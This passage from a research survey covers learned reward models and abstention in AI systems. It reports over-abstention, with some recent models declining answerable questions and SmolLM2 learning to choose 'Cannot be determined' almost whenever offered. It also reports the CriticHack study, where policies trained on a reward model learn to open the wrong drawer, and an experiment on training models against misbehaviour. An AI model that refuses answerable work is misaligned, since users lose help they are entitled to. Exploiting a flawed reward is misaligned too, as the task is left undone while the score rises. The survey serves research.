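An agent trained on a success classifier can also get stuck because every state it has seen scores close to zero. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives unfamiliar states a higher reward by estimating the probability of success with conditional normalized maximum likelihood.

1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and note the probability p₁ that it gives to success in s.
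2. Add s with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and note the probability p₀ that it gives to failure in s.
3. The estimate is p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₀).

If s is far from all the data, the classifier can easily fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the estimate is close to 1/2. If s lies among many failures, the classifier can't easily fit the label "success", so p₁ and the estimate are low.

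The estimate has an exact formula when the classifier treats every state separately. Suppose the agent has visited a state N times, with each visit counting as a failure, and the state appears G times among the success examples. Adding one success makes p₁ equal to (G + 1) ÷ (N + G + 1), and adding one failure makes p₀ equal to (N + 1) ÷ (N + G + 1). The estimate is therefore

(G + 1) ÷ (N + G + 2)

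A state that is not among the examples scores 1/2 before the first visit, 1/3 after one visit and 1/10 after eight. The agent receives this score as its reward, so it prefers states it hasn't visited. A real network also generalizes between states, so states that resemble the success examples score higher than other new ones. Retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long. MURAL instead trains a network in advance so that a single small adjustment approximates each retraining.

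In simulated mazes, the VICE agent got stuck at places that were close to the goal in a straight line but not along the corridors. The MURAL agent reached the goal after visiting about 70% of the possible states. It also learned several simulated manipulation tasks faster than VICE.

Like MURAL, El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity test tries both labels, but it abstains if both fit, whereas MURAL sends the agent towards such states. Under Chow's rule, a system that assigns a probability of 1/2 would abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than half the penalty for an error.

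The right response depends on whether a mistake is reversible. In a simulated maze, a wrong turn wastes a little time, and the agent learns from it. The same reward would encourage a household robot to handle crockery in ways it never had before, and it could break some. All of MURAL's experiments were in simulation.

### A reward model that passed its tests

Researchers increasingly use large reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Engineers usually trust these models if they separate successes from failures and if the robot's success rate rises in training. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues showed that a reward model can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

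Their reward models had learned from far more than a few examples. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the main one on over a million recorded runs from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the other on 45,000 scored runs.

In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A run is a wrong-object failure if the robot instead opens the upper drawer, which starts slightly open, more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues further trained a policy that had learned from demonstrations on each reward, with 5,040 attempts per training run. They then used the simulator to measure the drawers' positions, which the reward models were not given. They also tested some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

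| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real | Wrong object, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the true outcome raised success more and hardly changed wrong-object failures. The real robot showed the same pattern, but with 120 trials, the difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

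Robometer looked accurate because most failures are easy to recognise. On the starting policy's runs, its AUROC was 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, for separating successes from wrong-object failures. These made up about 17% of failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It had apparently learned to recognise a drawer being opened but not to identify the drawer named in the instruction.

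Robometer's published training method ends a run as soon as the model's probability of success exceeds 0.6, but this threshold did not help. In one set of drawer runs, the probability exceeded 0.6 in 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. The two findings are compatible, because success did rise in the drawer task. An accurate reward model can improve the success rate and still make one kind of failure more common.

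*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that low prediction error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret after optimization, where regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Prediction error is averaged over the data, so states that are rare there count for little, but the trained policy may spend most of its time in those states.

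### Why the wrong drawer became more common

Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If optimization is perfect, each possible run becomes more or less frequent according to its score r:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(r ÷ β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so scores matter more. If β is large, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is above the average for all runs, so wrong-object failures can become more common even if they don't outscore successes.

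Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most runs failed without achieving much and scored about 0.18. If every run got the average score for its outcome, with β = 0.5 the formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The other failures would fall from 69% to 47%.

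Stronger optimization can also reduce success if the highest-scoring outcomes are failures involving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues saw this in some runs of a second, more restricted training method.

The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one run out of seven. The search only had to make that mistake more frequent, rather than find a bizarre state that the reward model would wrongly score as a success.

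### Predicting and removing the failure

The formula requires only runs from the starting policy, so engineers can check a reward before training. They label each run by its outcome, score it with the reward model, and compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs those failures could replace.

Luo and colleagues used this check on a second task, in which a robot stacks a red cube while a decoy cube sits nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target. In one arrangement, decoy stacks scored higher on average than target stacks (0.67 versus 0.55), and training then raised the share of runs with decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no problem, and decoy stacks disappeared after training. The check was right in all nine comparisons, and Luo and colleagues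 had made seven of those predictions before training.

It also needs few runs, between 120 and 512. But someone has to label the wrong-object failures, so it covers only the kinds of failure people have thought of.

Their repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, the system returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video again, and has Robometer score the new version. On the drawer task, success then rose to 31.3%, while wrong-object failures rose only to 16.0%, about the same as with the true reward. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and targets only this kind of failure.

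*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores movements instead of end states. Its model is trained only on successful demonstrations. It predicts how the scene should change over the next half-second from the last few images and the instruction, then rewards the robot according to how well the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A robot that stalls near the goal or pushes an object past it scores badly, even if the scene looks almost finished.

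Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress, on closing a microwave door in simulation. Late in training, Robo-Dopamine's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded the true success rate by 0.222, compared with a gap of 0.001 for Dream2Reward. The evidence covers only a couple of simple tasks, and Dream2Reward also had large collections of demonstrations to learn from. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would reward smoothly opening the wrong drawer.

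### Conservative concepts

The remedies so far correct the classifier after the search has found a mistake, or guard against a known kind of mistake. A conservative concept is meant to leave fewer mistakes to find. It is a fairly simple concept, learned from the examples, that accepts as little as possible beyond them.

Arbital gives the example of a machine that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five negative examples. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the negative examples was poisoned. If the trainers add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, the machine may still not learn to avoid ricin. If they add ricin too, it may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine, so the trainers would have to think of every danger.

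The narrowest rule accepts only the exact arrangements of molecules in the five good burritos, so the machine could never make a sixth. A conservative concept should be broader than this, but narrow enough to keep the many properties that the five share and nobody thought to mention, such as containing no poison.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. The trainers want a fairly average one. Under the simplest concept, the system might make an extremely tiny screwdriver, because that is cheaper to make. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimization will often push the others to extreme values. Under the smallest concept, the system might report that it cannot make a screwdriver, since it can't copy any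 of the 10,000 exactly.

The concept also has to describe the objects, not just pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical on camera.

Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build the burrito with molecular machines, because burritos usually come from kitchens. If the examples show people carrying a box across a room on foot, it would walk too, even if it could fly.

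### Is it more than avoiding false positives?

One commenter on Arbital suggested an ordinary classifier that counts each false positive 100 times as heavily as a false negative, with a further penalty for complexity. Someone had replied earlier in the discussion that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the proposal needs a specific method for doing so. The examples may be ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed. If they include no poisoned burritos, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos incurs no penalty for doing so, however heavily false positives are weighted.

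*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post, suggests penalizing both a concept's complexity and the volume of input space it accepts. This would favour narrow concepts even without negative examples. The post reports no experiments, and the volume that a neural network accepts is hard to measure. Like distances and densities, the result would depend on how the system represents its inputs.

Training on difficult cases has its own problems, as Taylor and colleagues point out. People would need to label many strange objects correctly, and networks trained on these objects still accept other strange ones. Developers could instead train a critic to tell the system's products from the real examples, much as VICE does. But a critic can detect differences that the system cannot remove. If the system cannot reproduce the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, the critic could reject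 everything the system makes.

Nobody has settled on a definition. Taylor and colleagues suggest accepting only what is unambiguously positive. If that means every hypothesis must agree, the result is the tightest fit. They also say it is unclear whether there is a natural category of concepts that are neither the simplest nor the smallest.

### Loopholes and unusual steps

A conservative concept can still contain dangerous cases. If one acceptable burrito in a billion is poisonous, a machine that picks among them at random is fairly safe, but one that searches all of them for the cheapest could reliably find the poisonous one if the same property makes it both cheap and poisonous. Arbital acknowledges this and says that a conservatism rule must have no loopholes if it has to restrain powerful optimization.

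A strict rule also makes the system less useful, because a planner that allows only familiar steps would never propose a plan that is both new and better.

Arbital proposes letting the planner include unusual steps but flag them for a person to check before it acts. If molecular machinery really were the best way to make the burrito, the user would see that step and could refuse it. This recovers some of the lost usefulness, but it relies on the user understanding the step well enough to judge it, which is much harder than the question the remote operator got wrong about the school bus.

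A second suggestion is to count a case as unusual if it is the only acceptable one with the special property the optimizer selects for. A burrito that was by far the cheapest would then need approval, even if each of its features was normal. Arbital notes that this suggestion also has a difficulty, because everything the system plans is special in having been planned by the system.

Flagging also depends on the bad step being unusual. A check for unfamiliar steps would probably miss a robot opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one, because the movement and its result are both ordinary.

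## Language models given only examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. If the prompt lists several inputs with their answers and then a new input, the most likely continuation is an answer that follows the same pattern. The examples are usually few, so the result depends heavily on what the model learned in training.

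### One prompt, two rules

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which almost every example fits two rules. In one prompt, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", and the model has to transform "i".

| Rule | aa | hh | i | vvv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the letters | aaaa | hhhh | ii | vvvvvv |
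| Add two letters | aaaa | hhhh | iii | vvvvv |

An ideal learner would weigh the rules by Bayes' rule:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 90% for doubling and 10% for adding two. Both rules predict the first two examples perfectly, so those examples don't change the probabilities, and neither would a hundred more two-letter examples. A model that always outputs the most probable answer then writes "ii", without telling the user that another rule also fits. The example "vvv → vvvvv" would distinguish the two rules. Even if the learner allowed a 1% chance that an example would be wrong in exactly this way, the probability of doubling would fall from 90% to about 8%.

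Because a language model starts with strong preferences, a few examples are often enough, but the model can also settle on the wrong rule without any outward sign. It is also hard to work out afterwards which example decided the answer. Ye and colleagues tested several methods for this on six models, using prompts with exactly one deciding example, and none worked reliably across all the tasks.

Such a prompt also discourages questions, because every input comes with an answer and a question would break the pattern. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It gave three Qwen2.5 models five worked examples, including one unanswerable question with the reply "I don't know" and an explanation of what was missing. The 3-billion-parameter model then abstained on 59% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, though part of that increase may just be the model learning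 the required reply format. The 32-billion model went from 57% to 66%, and the 7-billion model stayed at about 46%.

Unrelated examples can also change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Russian question that literally asks how long crows lay eggs for but was meant to be about incubation. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs in a clutch. With one example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. With two, it gave the incubation time. This is only one case, but nobody choosing those examples would have expected them to affect a question about crows.

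### AmbiBench

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) measured how well the models of the time handled prompts whose examples fit more than one rule. In their benchmark, AmbiBench, the model labels sentences X or Y, and either of two features in each sentence could determine the label. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" might be labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" Y. "The researcher is in the meadow" is then X if the rule is about people and Y if it is about indoor locations. The benchmark has six such features, grouped into three pairs.

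In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences and an instruction that either named the feature or didn't. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, and the others did poorly. When it didn't, people and most models scored about 50%, as expected without that information. The exception was the task where the feature was the word "not", which people got right every time, presumably because they share a preference for treating "not" as the part that matters.

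In the second experiment, people and models labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the right answer after each. If the two features vary independently and evenly, the chance that k examples still fit both rules is 1 ÷ 2^(k−1). That is one in eight after four examples and under 1% after eight, so an ideal learner would soon stop making mistakes. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, who may have been tired or distracted, but no model came close to the ideal learner.

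Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it caught up with text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve davinci, so the improvement came from the ambiguity.

AmbiBench tests how quickly a model finds the intended rule. It doesn't test whether a model would abstain or ask for clarification, because the model must answer every prompt with X or Y, and even the ideal learner guesses at random while both rules still fit the examples.

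### Asking the user

A language model can ask about the rule directly, which a system limited to requesting labels cannot do.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether such questions are useful. They told GPT-4 to spend five minutes finding out what a person wanted, then had it predict that person's decisions on new cases. The decisions covered three topics: which online articles the person would read, which email addresses a form should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. Other participants instead wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles only, labelled examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic.

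The answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the descriptions or labels. Participants also reported that answering took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't thought of. But GPT-4 was told to ask questions, so the study doesn't show that a model would notice an ambiguity and ask about it unprompted.

A model can also detect that a question lacks information without identifying what is missing. Liang and colleagues tested this with unanswerable questions, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on 47% of them but correctly identified the missing information on only 2%. After the five worked examples, it correctly identified the missing information on 37%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, abstained on 52% and identified the missing information on 47%.

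In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train models to list the possible readings of a request, each with its own answer, which avoids the extra round of questions. For the letter puzzle, such a model would answer "ii if the rule is to double, iii if it is to add two". The training rewards models for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous request and penalises them for inventing alternatives when the request is clear. The trained models covered more valid answers than the baselines, both on conversational questions and on translating requests into formal queries.

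A robot that acts on an ambiguous instruction has to pick up one object or the other. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six vision-language models as robot planners, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. When the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, the models abstained 41.3% of the time on average. When it could have meant more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. Unlike an instruction that mentions a missing object, an ambiguous one always leaves the planner a plausible object to act on.

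### Requests that fit none of the options

Developers of a customer-service assistant typically give it examples of each kind of request it can handle. The standard test of how the assistant responds to other requests is CLINC150, a dataset with 150 kinds of request (called intents) in ten subject areas, plus requests that match none of them.

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, used CLINC150 to test a system that converts each request into features with BERT, an older language model. Their method predicts the system's mistakes from how close a request lies to a boundary between intents and how uncertain its wording makes its features. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 at picking out mistakes, against 0.52 for a method that uses only the uncertainty in the features.

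Newer language models can choose "none of these" as an ordinary answer, and the larger Qwen3 model in the earlier threshold experiments often did so correctly. It is less clear whether current models choose it for the right reason. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with the option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

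On a test where half the questions have no right answer, about 54% of ChatGPT Astra's abstentions would fall on those questions, compared with 50% if it abstained at random. Some abstentions when the right answer is present are reasonable, because the model may not know it. But the figures mostly reflect how inclined each model is to abstain in general, and depend very little on whether the question has a right answer.

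### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention in language models. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some depend on recent events or personal opinion, and some omit a fact or are unclear about what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem. Another language model judges whether each response meets this standard, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

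Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models abstain. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that training for reasoning reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. That average covers only two reasoning models, each compared with the model it was built from. One was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen2.5. Both also abstained less on unanswerable problems in maths and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort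 of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

By comparing models saved at successive points in training, Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the effect to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from written examples and human preferences, except on questions with missing facts, and then got worse during reinforcement learning. A decline is to be expected, because this training rewards right answers and gives no credit for recognizing that a question has none. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

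None of those 20 models is current. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models still abstained less with more reasoning effort, and size still mattered little. But newer results are much better for some models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by looking up satellite images. It includes 12 questions that the available evidence cannot settle, and each model attempted each of them three times. The table compares results on these questions with results on answerable questions about what an image shows.

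| Model | Abstained, evidence insufficient (of 36) | Abstained, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol almost always abstained when they should have and rarely did so otherwise. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on about a third or more of the answerable ones. They usually gave up on those answerable questions after two or three steps, without opening an image, whereas the runs that ended in an answer took five to ten steps. Twelve questions is a small sample, and these agents could check whether the evidence existed, which a model facing an Arctic science question could not. Still, failing to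 abstain is no longer the universal problem that AbstentionBench described, and several recent models now abstain too much.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still have information that something is wrong. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, maths problems that couldn't be answered, for example because a key fact had been deleted. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of these problems. In the other cases, the models either invented the missing fact or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

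Liu and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end. They also interrupted the reasoning and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been going in circles, it could correctly abstain when interrupted at some point.

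This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. The probe might also detect traces of how the researchers edited the problems. In another test, the models could often explain what was wrong with a problem, but the researchers had already revealed that it was unanswerable by asking them to explain why.

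The information is useful in practice. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that tracks these internal signals during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when they suggest that a problem has no answer. Abstention on the unsolvable problems rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable ones never fell by more than 2.5 points.

### Training a model to abstain

Liang and colleagues instead changed the model itself. They started with the 3-billion Qwen2.5 model and fine-tuned it on 4,600 written examples, some of which abstain and explain what is missing. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using these rewards (plus a point for correct formatting):

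| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", right explanation | −1 | 1 |

These rewards teach the model to recognise defective questions, but not to admit ignorance. When a question clearly has an answer that the model doesn't know, it loses a point for saying "I don't know" but faces no penalty for guessing. The penalty for abstaining does keep the model from abstaining too often, since without it the model abstained on 36% of answerable questions instead of 20%.

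The resulting model, Abstain-R1, improved far more on Abstain-Test, which draws on the same sources as the training data, than on the other two tests, which draw on different sources.

| Test | Abstained, unanswerable: before → after | Abstained, answerable: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | – |

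On SelfAware, the model had little room to improve but roughly halved its failures. On Abstain-QA, it still answered 60% of the questions it should have declined. The training therefore transferred only weakly to new material. The gains from training also look less impressive next to prompting, since five examples in the prompt had already brought the untrained model to 59% on Abstain-Test.

### Better abstaining or better answering?

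A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors because it picks better questions to skip or because it has become better at answering. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these two effects.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it skips 30 questions, including 25 it would have got wrong, it makes 15 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects five of those errors, the error rate falls to 14%, even though the model is no better at choosing which questions to skip.

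Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. They compared it with the untrained model plus a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. TruthRL's advantage came entirely from giving more accurate answers, since its abstentions were no better chosen. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with about 85% for the threshold.

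This suggests training the model only to answer well and using a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this, using a probe of the model's activations to score confidence. The average error rate was 26.0%, against 27.4% for TruthRL and 31.4% for the same kind of threshold without the extra training. The lead over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Two other abstention methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, did 8 to 9 points worse than the threshold approach. This fits the earlier result for image and table classifiers, where joint training did no better than a plain softmax threshold.

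A threshold can also be adjusted after training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered hardly changed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tries to make a trained model adjustable too, by adding to each prompt a sentence that conveys how much an abstention is worth.

These findings don't carry over directly to Abstain-R1, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The questions they used all have answers, so a better model needs to abstain less, but even a better model can't answer a question that never defines y.

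### A habit in place of a judgement

Examples of abstention, like other examples, can fit more than one rule. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added multiple-choice questions about two people to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B. The questions gave no basis for choosing between the two people, so the right answer was "unknown". These examples fit the rule "choose 'unknown' when the text doesn't settle the question", but they also fit "choose 'unknown' whenever it is an option".

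Rath then tested the models on school science questions that all have an answer, first with the usual four options and then with "Cannot be determined" as a fifth.

| Training data | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, five options | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| No abstention examples | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% abstention examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
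| 7% abstention examples | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% paired examples | 75% | 55% | 36% |

The models still knew the science, but they had learned to decline whenever they were given the option. In the paired version, each unanswerable question came with a near-identical answerable one, so always declining no longer fit the examples. This reduced the habit on science questions but didn't remove it, and on questions about people this model also declined almost everything, answerable or not.

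The habit also spread to other tests. When paired examples made up 0.5% of the training data, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on 39% of harder science questions and 33% of exam questions from many subjects, up from 7% and 13% for the original model. It never chose this option on a test of common sense, where the option came sixth and so had a letter the model had not seen in training. The model had apparently learned something about the layout of the options. Mixing the formats of the abstention examples prevented the habit, but the model also lost the original's correct abstentions.

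### Adding reasons to the examples

Developers can also narrow down what examples mean by explaining them. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that training its model Claude on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching the principles behind the behaviour could work better. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on responses in which it passed up a chance to misbehave, in situations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3%.

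In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations. Models fine-tuned on identical demonstrations could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. In terms of the letter puzzle, the examples fitted both rules, and the documents changed each rule's starting probability.

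According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value, and it was not enough for the two to appear together. Specifications that gave reasons for their rules also generalised better than bare lists of rules.

Those experiments are about misbehaviour, and it isn't clear that reasons help as much with abstention. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Abstain-R1 without the extra reward for correctly explaining what was missing. It abstained on 64.5% of unanswerable questions and 17.2% of answerable ones, compared with 68.1% and 20.4% with the reward. The reward made the model abstain slightly more often on both kinds of question but didn't clearly help it tell them apart. Both versions had already learned from written examples that included reasons, so the comparison tests only the effect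 of the reward.
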